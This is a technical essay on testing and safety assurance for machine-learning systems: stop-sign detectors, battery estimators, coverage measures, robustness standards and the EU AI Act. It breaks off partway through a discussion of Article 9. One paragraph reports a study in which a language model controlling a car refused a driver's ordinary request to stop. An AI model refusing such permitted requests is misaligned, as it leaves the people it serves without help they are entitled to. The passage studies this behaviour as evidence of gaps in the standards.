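Developers may not need to fill every cell. Werling and colleagues assume that a few features and simple interactions usually account for most of the variation in performance, and they use designed experiments to find them. In one simulation, they tested how four features affect the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle. They found no effect of the obstacle's orientation in 100 trials that changed one feature at a time. They then tested all 16 combinations of a low and a high value for each feature, using 96 trials, and found that orientation had a large effect when the car was fast but none when it was slow.

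A similar experiment could show which combinations of rain, fog and glare need more images. Counting images one feature at a time would not identify these combinations, and the table that Hawkins uses to check the data has columns only for single levels of rain, fog and glare. Another compromise would be to cover every pair of values, as on the press.

### Filling the gaps with synthetic images

Hawkins meets the data requirements partly by adjusting the German images. The camera that took them differs from the one on the target vehicle but has comparable performance and the same resolution. The developers remove signs that do not exist in Britain, but this does not add the British signs that do not exist in Germany. To balance the classes, they merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. They also train the people who draw the boxes and check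 a random sample of their work.

There are too few images with heavy rain, so the developers create synthetic ones. They add fog with simple mathematical models, and rain and glare with generative AI. This fills a gap they already know about and takes little work, because the sign has not moved and they can reuse the original labels. But a thousand rainy versions of 40 photographs still show only 40 signs, and the network learns from the generator's version of rain, which may omit effects of real rain such as drops on the windscreen and a shiny road.

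Hawkins has people inspect random samples of the AI-generated images. They will notice images that look wrong, but a network can respond to patterns that people do not see. Developers therefore need a comparison with real data, as they do with a simulator. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) also calls for this comparison. For example, they could film a few hundred signs in real heavy rain. If the network misses 2% of signs in synthetic rain and 8% in real rain, developers should not rely on the synthetic result.

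People who took no part in the development assemble a separate verification dataset for the final tests. They add images at the extremes of each feature, and combinations that experts consider hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Focusing on these cases is a sensible use of limited effort, and separating the two groups makes it harder for developers to fit the network to the test. The separation is less useful if both groups create fog with the same formula, because the network may then score well only because it has learned the formula.

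### What a haze level of 0.5 means

Fog is especially difficult for the vehicle's camera, so Hawkins tests it with a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. The method mixes every pixel with a uniform haze colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour.

The haze level ε runs from 0, where the image is unchanged, to 1, where it is a single solid colour. The testers repeatedly halve the range of ε to narrow down the level at which the network starts to get an image wrong. Hawkins reports that the selected network kept its mAP at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, where each pixel is half image and half haze.

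The robustness requirement covers fog up to "high", but Hawkins does not specify the haze level this means. Haze level can be roughly calculated from visibility, commonly defined as the distance at which fog reduces contrast to 5%. If the visibility is V metres, a sign d metres away has a haze level of 1 − 0.05^(d/V). At 80 metres, the level reaches 0.5 when visibility is about 350 metres. In dense fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the level at 80 metres is 0.91, and it falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign. The result therefore supports the 80-metre requirement in light fog but not in dense fog.

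Even this may be too generous, because Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that uniform haze is a simplification. The result may also describe a different network. Hawkins calls the selected network "Model 3b", and Paterson and colleagues had tested a "model 3B" that sorted small cropped images of seven speed-limit signs. If the curve comes from their experiment, it illustrates the method but is not evidence about a stop-sign detector.

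### Yellow street lighting

The six features do not include the colour of the light. Low-pressure sodium lamps, which were common on British streets for decades, give off almost pure yellow light that makes red paint look dark brown. Suppose the network relies on the red of a stop sign and misses every sign lit mainly by these lamps.

As with the mesh glove on the press, the developers could follow the whole process without discovering this. They could make dark images by darkening daytime photographs, in which the sign would still be red. The independent testers would concentrate on the extremes of the same six features, and the experts might not think of lamps. The network could then score at least 0.90 in all 1,728 combinations.

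The network could even meet the vehicle-level requirement in actual use. If signs under yellow lamps account for 2% of the relevant frames, and the network detects none of these but 97% of the rest, it succeeds in 95.06% of frames overall. But the car of a driver who lives on a street with these lamps would still miss the same stop sign every night.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 provides for the unexpected

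ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to refine their definition of the input space, the range of inputs the AI system has to handle. In Hawkins's example, they begin with a rough operational design domain (ODD) and add detail as they learn which features affect the output. If a night drive reveals the missed signs, they can add lamp colour to the list and update the requirements, data and tests. With three colours, the number of combinations rises from 1,728 to 5,184. The list improves over time, but somebody has to notice a failure or think of a feature before it can be added.

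Developers must also report known insufficiencies to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, including cases where the AI system meets its requirements in only part of the input space. In the fog example, the vehicle team could limit the car's speed. Ignoring reaction time, a car braking gently at 2 metres per second squared can stop within 23 metres from about 35 km/h. Hawkins mentions the option of requiring the system to work only up to a certain level of fog. The reporting requirement is probably ISO's most useful provision for a weakness that developers have found, because the car can be made safer without improving the network, but it does not help with yellow lamps until someone discovers that problem.

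ISO comes closest to addressing the lamp problem when it requires evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". A network has unintended functionality if, for instance, it recognises stop signs partly by their grey poles. Paterson and colleagues found an unintended property in both of the networks they examined. One of the seven speed-limit classes seemed almost immune to haze, but only because both networks assigned a blank, haze-coloured image to that class.

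Hawkins lists this requirement but describes no test specifically for it. ISO's methods for choosing test cases include analysing the requirements, dividing inputs into equivalent classes, trying boundary values, and guessing likely errors from experience. If the requirements omit yellow lamps, only guessing is likely to lead a tester to them. Skoglund and colleagues also suggest searching for errors by analysing the network itself, and using explainability techniques to find what its decisions depend on. If such a technique showed a strong dependence on red, an engineer might well ask when a stop sign does not look red. ISO does not specify how much confidence is enough, so the developers and whoever reviews their argument have to decide.

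Any surprises that remain will have to come to light after release, when ISO expects makers to collect field data and re-evaluate the argument.

### A battery estimator inside a safety cage

Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, thermal runaway, in which the battery heats uncontrollably. Their design therefore includes a "safety cage", a conventional run-time monitor that checks the voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. Engineers can develop the monitor under ISO 26262 and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the network.

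To see how the network responds to faulty sensors, the researchers forced one binary digit in each of a series of recorded readings to stay at 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors. One of these faults had no effect until the charge fell below about 44%, so a test with a full battery would not have revealed it. The readings were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the affected digit was already 1 while the voltage reading was above 0.5. Below that, the fault could turn a reading of 0.4 into 1.6, outside the scale on which the network was trained.

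The fault turns an ordinary situation into an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. A simple range check would detect a reading of 1.6 but not a stop sign under a yellow lamp. A map of known stop signs could perhaps serve as a monitor for the camera, although it would omit temporary signs. The safety cage may also fail if the network and the monitor share a faulty voltage sensor, because both would receive the wrong reading. Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor for future work.

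### Models that the car maker did not train

Hawkins's data requirements are most useful when the car maker controls the training data. Even the stop-sign detector started as a network from an autonomous truck, and the five requirements do not cover the data used to train that network. This gap is much larger for language models, which car makers usually buy from AI companies.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover gave 30 spoken commands to an open-source system in which a language model chooses the car's next action. They repeated the test with four models. When a driver said "Stop here please", the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, refused to help. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens, and the models are no longer current. The researchers conclude that the solutions in ISO/PAS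 8800 are incomplete for such systems, partly because the standard has only a few short sections on whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend. A car maker that buys a model can test it and limit its outputs, but it has never seen the training data, so it cannot trace a refusal to stop to a gap in that data.

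## Software-testing standards and what coverage means for a learned model

A car maker can test a model without having seen its training data, and the general standards for software testing describe how. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series sets out test processes, documents and techniques for any kind of software. Part 11, *Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, 2020), is a Technical Report that introduces AI testing to testers who are new to AI. Unlike the report, the Technical Specification TS 42119-2 (November 2025) contains requirements as well as guidance on applying the series to AI.

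Both documents address test coverage, which is the share of a defined set of conditions, combinations or internal states that the tests have exercised. The right-hand column is based on the final draft of May 2025.

| | TR 29119-11 | TS 42119-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Combinatorial, back-to-back, A/B, metamorphic, exploratory and adversarial | Common software tests, specialist tests of data quality and of AI models, and static tests of systems built from expert knowledge |
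| Coverage measures | Neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage | Common software measures and specialist measures for AI |

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 takes a risk-based approach, in which testers identify the risks in an AI system, its development and its maintenance, then choose techniques to suit them. For the stop-sign detector, testers would test the data if the risk was that the training images contained too little heavy rain, and the model if the risk was that the network overreacted to small changes. This directs effort to where it matters most, provided that someone has identified the risk.

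The draft's normative references, which users must also apply, are the 29119 parts on test processes and test documentation. They do not include the part on techniques, so ISO/IEC seems firmer about how testers plan and record their work than about which techniques they use. The European standards body ETSI has a similar guide, TR 103910, which also describes risk-based testing, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*.

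### The oracle problem

ISO/IEC calls the oracle problem the main challenge in testing AI. An oracle is whatever gives the tester the right answer for an input. For a brake controller it can be the written specification, but for photographs it is usually a person. If a person needs ten seconds to check a video frame, one hour of video at 25 frames per second takes 250 hours to check. People can also disagree, and some answers arrive late. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a cancer therapy will work.

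Back-to-back testing replaces the oracle with a second version of the system, such as an older product or one from another team. Testers give both versions the same inputs and examine the cases where the answers differ. Suppose two networks look for stop signs in a million unlabelled frames, and each is wrong in 10,000 of them, with 4,000 of those errors shared. They will disagree on 12,000 frames. Testers who check only those frames can find 6,000 of each network's errors.

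They will not find the 4,000 shared errors, because the networks agree on those frames. For example, two networks that recognize stop signs by their red color could both miss one under a yellow street lamp.

Metamorphic testing needs only one network. A tester starts with a rule about how a change to the input should affect the output, applies the change, and compares the outputs before and after. If the tester adds light rain to a picture of a road sign, the network should still detect the sign. Other rules predict a specific change in the output, so if the tester mirrors a picture of a bend, a network that steers a car should turn the wheel the other way. Two early tools used this method. DeepTest altered pictures of roads and checked the steering angle, and DeepRoad used a generative network to change the weather.

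A network can pass a metamorphic test by being consistently wrong, for example by missing a sign both before and after rain is added to the picture. The rule can also stop being true when the change is large, because no network should be expected to find a sign that the tester has covered in artificial snow. The tester also has to think of the change. Recolouring a few hundred daytime pictures could expose the problem with yellow lamps, but a tester would only try this if they already suspected that colour matters.

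### Pairwise testing of the stop-sign detector

Combinatorial testing is a way to manage large numbers of combinations. The stop-sign detector has six features with 1,728 full combinations. In pairwise testing, testers require only that every pair of values from two different features occurs in at least one test. Rain, fog and glare have four values each, while light, hidden part and damage have three each, so the number of pairs is

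3 × (4 × 4) + 9 × (4 × 3) + 3 × (3 × 3) = 48 + 108 + 27 = 183.

One image has a value for each of the six features, so it contains 15 pairs at once. Testers need at least 16 images, because rain and fog alone form 16 pairs, and about 20 are enough for all 183. (Some pairs may be impossible in practice, and testers can leave those out.)

Twenty images are enough to reveal any failure that depends on only one or two values. For example, if the network always misses signs in heavy rain after dark, at least one of the images will show this, whatever the values of the other four features.

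Testing can easily miss failures that depend on a combination of three values. Suppose the network fails only when heavy rain, darkness and severe damage to the sign occur together. The six features have 847 possible triples of values, and each image contains 20 of them, so 20 images can include at most 400, fewer than half. Testers can require every triple instead, but they will need at least 64 images and can still miss failures that depend on four values.

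Pairwise testing also suits ordinary software better than it suits a network. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) uses real faults from programs such as the Linux kernel. Each fault is tied to certain combinations of values, and a test can detect it by including one of those combinations. A network usually fails on only some of the inputs that share a combination. If it misses 20% of signs in heavy rain after dark, a single image has only a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and testers need 14 independent images for a 95% chance. Testing every pair with 14 images would take at least 224 images, which is still practical.

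Accuracy on a combinatorial test set is a poor estimate of accuracy in use. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) chose test images for an object detector to cover every combination of two, three or four labels. The detector's accuracy on these sets never matched the figure its developers had stated, and the images became less like the training data as the coverage requirement became stricter. This is expected, because a combinatorial set gives thick fog about as much weight as clear weather.

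In a second experiment, Wiesbrock and Großmann tested a pedestrian classifier with a stated accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets that weighted all label combinations equally gave a significantly different accuracy. The results were closer to the stated accuracy when images were chosen by how common each label was, and closer still when the selection also accounted for correlations between labels, such as age and height. It made little difference whether the frequencies came from the dataset or were estimated from public statistics. But the stated accuracy came from the developers' own data, so the experiment shows that the method is consistent with those data. It doesn't show that either the stated accuracy or the method's estimate is right for a real street.

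I would use pairwise tests to find failures, since relatively few are needed, and measure accuracy separately, which requires tests that cover situations in the proportions found in actual use.

The second job can take many tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that, for a single combination of conditions, checking a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, takes 9,326 tests, of which at most 513 may fail. Repeating this for all 1,728 combinations would take about 16 million tests. They therefore suggest concentrating on combinations that are common or have uncertain results.

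The calculation assumes that a failure is equally likely for every image within a combination. This is false if, for example, "dark" includes both white and yellow street lamps and the network fails only under yellow ones. Testers should then divide the category further, but they can do so only if they notice the difference.

### Neuron coverage

The other measures in TR 29119-11 look inside the network. A neural network consists of many small computing units called neurons, each of which produces a number for every input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test:

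neuron coverage = neurons that exceed the threshold at least once / all neurons.

A neuron coverage figure means little without the activation threshold, which the tester chooses. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network of six neurons. One input activates four of them at a threshold of 0, for a coverage of 67%, but only one at a threshold of 0.75, for a coverage of 17%.

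Some related measures require more than a high output. Sign change coverage requires a neuron's output to be positive in one test and negative in another. Sign-sign coverage also depends on whether such a change in one neuron changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

Neuron coverage is based on statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. Tests can't reveal a mistake in a statement they never run. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage along with a tool that alters images until several similar networks disagree about them, which is a form of back-to-back testing. The paper found that neuron coverage distinguished between sets of test inputs much better than code coverage did, and that aiming for higher neuron coverage made the generated images more diverse.

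Unlike a program statement, a neuron usually has no separate role, and high neuron coverage can be very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and notes that testers could still find failures afterward.

### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy measures how far a network's internal response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data. In a common version, testers record the outputs of a layer of neurons for the test input. Among the training images the network puts in the same class, they find the one with the most similar outputs. They then divide the distance to that image by the distance from that image to the nearest one in another class. If the distances are 3 and 6, the surprise is 0.5. A value well above 1 means the input is far from the training images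 in its class.

To turn surprise scores into a coverage measure, testers divide the range between a chosen lower and upper limit into equal intervals. If the test inputs fall into 600 of 1,000 intervals, surprise coverage is 60%. The measure is appealing for unknown situations because testers can raise coverage by adding inputs unlike the training data. But an unfamiliar input can still get a low surprise score if the network ignores the feature that makes it unfamiliar. On the press, for example, this could happen with a hand in a steel mesh glove.

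### Do high scores mean that tests find more faults?

The early evidence for these measures came mostly from adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network err. Coverage tended to rise when researchers added such images to a test set. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that researchers found faults this way because they were searching for adversarial images, and that the high coverage contributed little.

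Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the connection more directly by generating 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images, for eight networks that classified pictures or steered cars. They used two standard methods for creating adversarial images and added a term that pushed more neurons to activate. Neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of images that fooled the network in only two of 64 results, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports that the more elaborate sign-sign coverage did no better. Its correlation with the share of adversarial images was −0.54 across 200 test sets of 1,000 images.

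Adversarial images are designed to fool a network, which makes them an odd substitute for failures caused by fog or unusual gloves. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) instead used ordinary mistakes, grouping similar misclassified images and treating each group as one fault. To check this approach, the researchers retrained two networks on most of the images in a group. The retrained networks correctly classified about two thirds of the group's remaining images but fewer than a third of those in other groups, so the groups seem to reflect partly separate weaknesses.

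They then drew 60 random test sets at each of several sizes and counted the faults each set revealed. For one network that classifies small photographs, the correlation with faults was between −0.05 and 0.08 for the likelihood-based version of surprise coverage and between −0.22 and 0.22 for neuron coverage. A simple measure of how much the images differ from one another correlated more strongly, at 0.25 to 0.32, but even 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in faults between test sets.

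Later work has also found little support for neuron-based measures. A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), cites studies that found only weak correlations between these measures and robustness, or no strong positive ones. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (September 2026) included two of the measures among 23 existing methods for choosing which inputs to test first, but described this type as less effective. It excluded three others because earlier studies had found little connection between them and faults.

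Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower a newer coverage measure, which scores how widely neurons' outputs spread. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The measure's designers ignored any test that would lower the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

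Kim, who helped develop surprise adequacy, and colleagues also defend coverage against part of the criticism. They argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties, because a test set made up entirely of strange cases may find many faults while leaving most ordinary cases untested. The distinction is fair, but a developer who presents a coverage figure in a safety case presumably wants it to count as evidence that few faults remain, and the experiments give little support for that.

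The question is not completely settled, because nobody has a comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks. In the meantime, Kim and colleagues recommend using deliberately damaged networks, or mutants. Testers can judge a test set by the share of mutants whose behaviour it distinguishes from the original network's. In one comparison with 101 mutants, ordinary test images exposed 44, and slightly altered images, which had not changed the original network's answers, exposed 46.

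Input distribution coverage may be more promising. A second network compresses each image into a few learned features, and testers count how many combinations of those features their test images include, much as in pairwise testing. Kim and colleagues describe the measure's correlation with fault detection as strong. In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) cite interviews in which practitioners found such measures hard to use, partly because some had no public software. Kao and colleagues have combined several of the measures in one tool.

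### Searching for failures in simulation

Testers can use a program to search for failures instead of working through a list. The program runs a scenario in a simulator, scores how close the system came to failing, changes the scenario and repeats. For the stop-sign detector, it might vary the fog and the angle of the sun, keep the changes that lower the network's confidence, and continue until the network misses the sign. Such a search can concentrate on a narrow range of dangerous conditions that random tests would rarely reach.

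Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, give this job to AI agents. Their test system is a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. It had learned to do so from 15 million random scenarios. The search has four steps:

1. One language model writes a layout of tiles and obstacles, based on a description of the room, the robot and the safety requirements.
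2. A second language model criticises the layout, and the first revises it.
3. The simulator runs the layout 50 times and counts successes, collisions and tiles visited.
4. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times, or visits fewer than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes a similar layout. Otherwise it writes one that differs from recent attempts.

The researchers compared 512 scenarios from the agents with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed about 80% of its runs in the random scenarios. In the agents' scenarios, it completed fewer runs and had more collisions. It had trouble with dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point, and in one such layout it had 144 collisions in 50 runs. Under ISO 21448, finding such a layout moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and the developers can now train the robot on similar layouts.

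It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the agents' ingenuity. They usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, whereas the random generators also produced many easy rooms with only a few. A random generator that always used the maximum would be a better comparison. Some of the agents' layouts had more than ten obstacles, so a few of the failures may fall outside the conditions the robot was supposed to handle.

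The agents also explored less of the room, tending to place obstacles along eight compass directions. Hodge and colleagues accept this as a trade-off for concentrating on difficult cases and recommend using random scenarios as well. They acknowledge that their method has no absolute measure of coverage, since its purpose is to find unknown scenarios.

### Surprises inside and outside the chosen space

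The main objection to all these coverage figures is that they depend on what a person chose to count. Suppose 20 images, all in white light, cover all 183 pairs of stop-sign feature values. If the testers add lamp colour as a seventh feature with three values, the number of pairs rises to 246. The same images cover 204 of them, so coverage falls from 100% to 83% although neither the images nor the network has changed. Jöckel and colleagues similarly note that experts may leave out a factor such as snow on a traffic sign.

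Coverage measures that need no written list of conditions can also miss situations absent from the data. Neuron coverage measures how many of one particular network's neurons the tests activate, and input distribution coverage uses features learned from existing images. If all those images show white light, lamp colour is unlikely to be one of the features.

A defender of search can reply that designers may know the boundaries of a space without knowing what happens inside it. This reply is valid but limited. The designers of the robot's room knew that it could contain ten obstacles, but not that a cluster near the start would trap the robot. Similarly, the stop-sign features include glare at 30 and 60 degrees, and a search could discover that the network fails at 43 degrees. A table with 100% coverage would not reveal this failure because it does not include that angle.

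The search in Hodge and colleagues' system is limited to scenarios that follow a fixed format, with fields for tiles and obstacles. If a language model adds a new field, the software treats it as an error. It would therefore reject a proposal to turn off the lights, although the researchers mention a night mode as a possible extension. For unknown situations, it might be more useful to ask the language model for missing conditions before the format is fixed and have engineers review its suggestions, although the longer list could still be incomplete.

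Developers also cannot convert a search result directly into a risk estimate. If the robot fails in a quarter of the scenarios a search selected for difficulty, its failure rate in ordinary use could be far lower. If a search finds no failures, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor. To estimate how often a system will meet types of scenario that nobody has seen yet, developers need records of actual use, such as those from the test drives for an automatic brake under ISO 21448.

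## The draft robustness standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 and the EU AI Act

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when conditions change, including changes for which the developers collected no training data. ISO/IEC 24029-3 is a draft standard for measuring the robustness of neural networks with statistical methods. The text of 8 December 2025 is the latest public version, and ISO's catalogue lists no step after the close of voting. The European Union's AI Act legally requires some systems to be robust but contains no test for robustness, so companies that have to comply will need methods like those in the draft.

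### Robustness in the quality model

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a standard list of characteristics for specifying and evaluating AI systems. The first edition appeared in 2023, and voting on a draft of the second closed on 12 March 2026. That draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances". Functional correctness means giving correct results with the precision that users need. No developer can test every circumstance, and according to a note in the draft, machine learning systems do not usually give correct results in all of them. The definition is therefore an ideal, and developers can only measure how close a system comes to it in the circumstances they choose to test.

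The model places robustness under reliability, together with fault tolerance and recoverability. It places failing safely under a separate characteristic, safety. For example, a press that stops for a harmless but unfamiliar rag fails safely but is not robust, because its output is wrong. A system can also be robust and perform badly, if its performance is about equally bad everywhere.

### The German speech recogniser

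ISO (2025) distinguishes between robustness inside and outside a network's intended domain, which is the range of inputs that its developers meant it to process and is similar to a car's operational design domain (ODD). ISO's example is a speech recogniser for German as people speak it in Germany. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain, such as distant voices in the background, a poor microphone, a corrupted audio file, or English technical terms that have become part of German. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness concerns conditions outside it, such as an Austrian speaker, because Austrian German has some different words and pronunciations.

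For in-domain robustness, ISO suggests applying a known disturbance and counting failures. For example, testers could add an increasingly loud hum to speech recordings and note when the transcription changes. For OOD robustness, ISO suggests measuring how much performance drops between the two domains.

### The performance-drop test

Suppose a company in Germany installs the recogniser in lifts so that trapped passengers can call for help by voice. Austrian visitors will use these lifts too, even if the company never sells one in Austria. Under ISO's draft, the company would test the recogniser in four steps:

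1. Define and document the intended domain, which is German as spoken in Germany.
2. Name the alternative domain, which is Austrian German.
3. Decide on the largest acceptable drop in performance before the test, and justify it.
4. Measure performance in both domains in the same way and subtract one result from the other.

The company chooses a limit of five percentage points and compares two products by the share of calls for help that they recognise.

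| | German callers | Austrian callers | Drop | Result | Missed per 1,000 Austrian calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A | 96% | 89% | 7 points | Fails | 110 |
| Recogniser B | 70% | 69% | 1 point | Passes | 310 |

Recogniser B passes although it misses almost three times as many Austrian calls as Recogniser A. This is because robustness is defined as maintaining a level of performance, however low that level is. The company could even make Recogniser A pass by lowering its performance for Germans to 93%, because the fall to 89% for Austrians would then be only four points. ISO treats performance and robustness as separate properties, so a careful company would set a minimum for each. If it also required at least 85% in both domains, Recogniser B would fail.

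An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the recogniser also takes requests for floors, and only 20 of 1,000 test phrases are calls for help. If it misses ten more of those calls from Austrians than from Germans, and handles everything else equally well, its overall performance is only one point lower for Austrians, so it would pass despite missing at least half of their calls for help. ISO requires metrics that suit the task, which here should mean scoring calls for help separately.

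Chance can also affect the result. ISO's rule compares the measured drop with the limit and leaves no margin for sampling error. If the company tests 500 calls from each group and measures 96% and 92%, the drop is four points and the recogniser passes the five-point limit, but the 95% confidence interval for the true drop runs from about one point to seven. With the same measured rates, the company would need to test about 3,000 calls from each group to show with 95% confidence that the true drop is below five points.

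ISO also requires the main difference between the two sets of recordings to be the one under test. If the company recorded Germans in its own lifts and took Austrian speech from old telephone calls, part of the drop could come from the telephone line. If the line accounted for four of Recogniser A's seven points, the accent would account for only about three, and the recogniser should pass. ISO also describes paired data, in which only one property differs within each pair. The company could approximate this by having Germans and Austrians read the same sentences in the same lift.

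### Choosing the limit

ISO gives no values for these limits. Developers base them on the task, the intended domain, the use, existing knowledge and good practice. They should normally set the limits at the start of a project, but they can wait until they have measured a baseline during development. A company that already suspects a seven-point drop could then set a limit of ten points.

A universal limit on the drop in accuracy would make little sense, because a seven-point drop matters less for film subtitles than for calls for help. Developers could instead derive the limit from the risk. Suppose the company expects 200 Austrian calls a year and accepts one unanswered call a year. If passengers press the alarm button after 95% of missed voice calls, the recogniser may miss 20 calls. It must therefore recognise at least 90%, which allows Recogniser A a drop of six points from 96%. At 89%,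 Recogniser A narrowly fails, with 1.1 unanswered calls a year, while Recogniser B would leave 3.1 unanswered. This calculation ranks the two products correctly, but the company has to know how often Austrians call and how often passengers press the button.

### Alternative domains that nobody named

The bigger problem for unknown situations is that the company has to identify Austrian German before it can test the recogniser on it. Once it has collected Austrian recordings, Austrian German is no longer an unknown situation. A good result also doesn't show how the recogniser will handle someone calling through a breathing mask, which the team may not have considered.

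ISO allows a broader choice, up to all inputs outside the intended domain. In the example, this means every other form of German, including those of Belgium, Luxembourg, Liechtenstein and local communities elsewhere. Testers would still have to find recordings of each, and a list based on places would miss inputs that differ in other ways, such as speech through a breathing mask.

ISO makes the more modest claim that testing the recogniser on Austrian German can help users understand the consequences of using it there and inform decisions about risk, without implying that the developers designed it for that dialect. This is a good reason to run the test. After finding that Recogniser A misses 11% of Austrian calls, the company could make the alarm button more prominent or send every unclear call to a person. But it shouldn't present the result as evidence about unfamiliar speech in general.

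The draft also contains a "bottom-up" process, in which developers collect field data on failures to find types of disturbance they did not know about. This could identify the breathing mask as a disturbance, but only after the recogniser had missed a call. Once a system is in use, ISO requires developers to regularly collect data that represent its actual use and test them against the original limits. This helps against drift, although somebody has to label the new recordings.

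### Searching for rare failures

Another group of methods estimates how often a disturbance will cause a failure, without specifying the disturbance in advance. Suppose one random noise pattern in a million makes the recogniser miss a clear call for help. Testers would need about 3 million random patterns for a 95% chance of finding one. With multi-level splitting, they can keep the 10% of patterns that bring the recogniser closest to failing, create variations of those, and repeat. Six rounds that each keep 10% of the patterns correspond to a probability of 0.1^6, or one in a million. With 1,000 patterns per round, this takes about 6,000 tests.

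ISO notes that such a search offers no guarantee, unlike some of the formal methods in Part 2 of the series, but it can explore more widely and produce counterexamples. The testers still choose the kind of noise, so the figure of one in a million applies only to that noise and does not measure how the system would handle an unfamiliar dialect.

ISO also suggests measuring uncertainty, and treats consistently confident predictions as a sign of robustness. This seems risky outside the intended domain, because networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, as ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns. For example, a recogniser could confidently transcribe "heuer" (an Austrian word for "this year") as "Feuer" ("fire").

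### Changes in proportion

ISO's definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness includes familiar inputs that occur in different proportions than the system was designed for. In its example, developers design a speech recogniser for equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the people who use it are men. This is a distribution shift, yet the draft discusses robustness to distribution shift under the heading of in-domain robustness.

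The heading may be a drafting slip, since ISO refers readers to the same passage for both kinds of robustness. The heading still matters because developers must document which kind they are testing, and ISO recommends different methods for each. Two companies could both follow the draft but label the same change in proportions differently and test it with different methods.

Performance drop is also a weak test for such changes. Suppose the recogniser understands 98% of men's calls and 88% of women's, which averages 93% with equal numbers of calls from each. It would understand 96% of calls in a building where 80% of callers are men, and 90% where 80% are women. That second result is only three points below the average, so it passes the test. Yet in every building, a woman's call is six times as likely as a man's to go unrecognised. Separate results for men and women would show this, and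 ISO does require developers to check each part of the intended domain against its own limit.

### Detecting unfamiliar speech

A company can also achieve robustness through organisational measures, such as transferring a call to a person when the recogniser detects unfamiliar speech. Testers then measure the out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which ISO treats separately from the network's own robustness and describes as the ability to flag inputs "completely out" of the system's data distribution. Austrian German is much closer to the training data than such inputs, so a detector that flags every call in Turkish might still miss most calls in Austrian German. The company would need to test the detector on Austrian speech as well.

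### Eight terms for "domain"

All these tests depend on where the domain ends, but the standards use different names for the domain. *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems*, a proposal from the same ISO/IEC committee, gives eight example terms, including "operational domain", "data domain", "context of use" and "design envelope". It notes that some documents use different terms for the same thing, while others use one term with different meanings or without a clear definition.

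This can change a test result even though the recogniser stays the same. Suppose the company sells its lifts throughout Germany but recorded its training data only in Hamburg and Berlin. A passenger with a strong Bavarian accent is inside the intended domain but outside the domain of the data. If the company counts Bavarian recordings as in-domain, they may lower the baseline, which makes the drop for Austrians look smaller than it would if the company treated Bavarian speech as an alternative domain.

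The committee planned a Technical Specification with separate entries for design, testing, data, operation and other domains. It aimed to publish in December 2026, but in June ISO still listed the project as newly registered. The proposal gives regulation as a reason for the work, which it calls especially relevant to EU countries because the European Commission has requested standards for the AI Act.

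### Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. A system is high-risk if its use is on the Act's list, or if it is a safety component of a product that needs a third-party safety assessment under EU law. The lift company's recogniser would probably count as high-risk because it is meant to get help to trapped passengers.

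Article 9 concerns risk management. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must:

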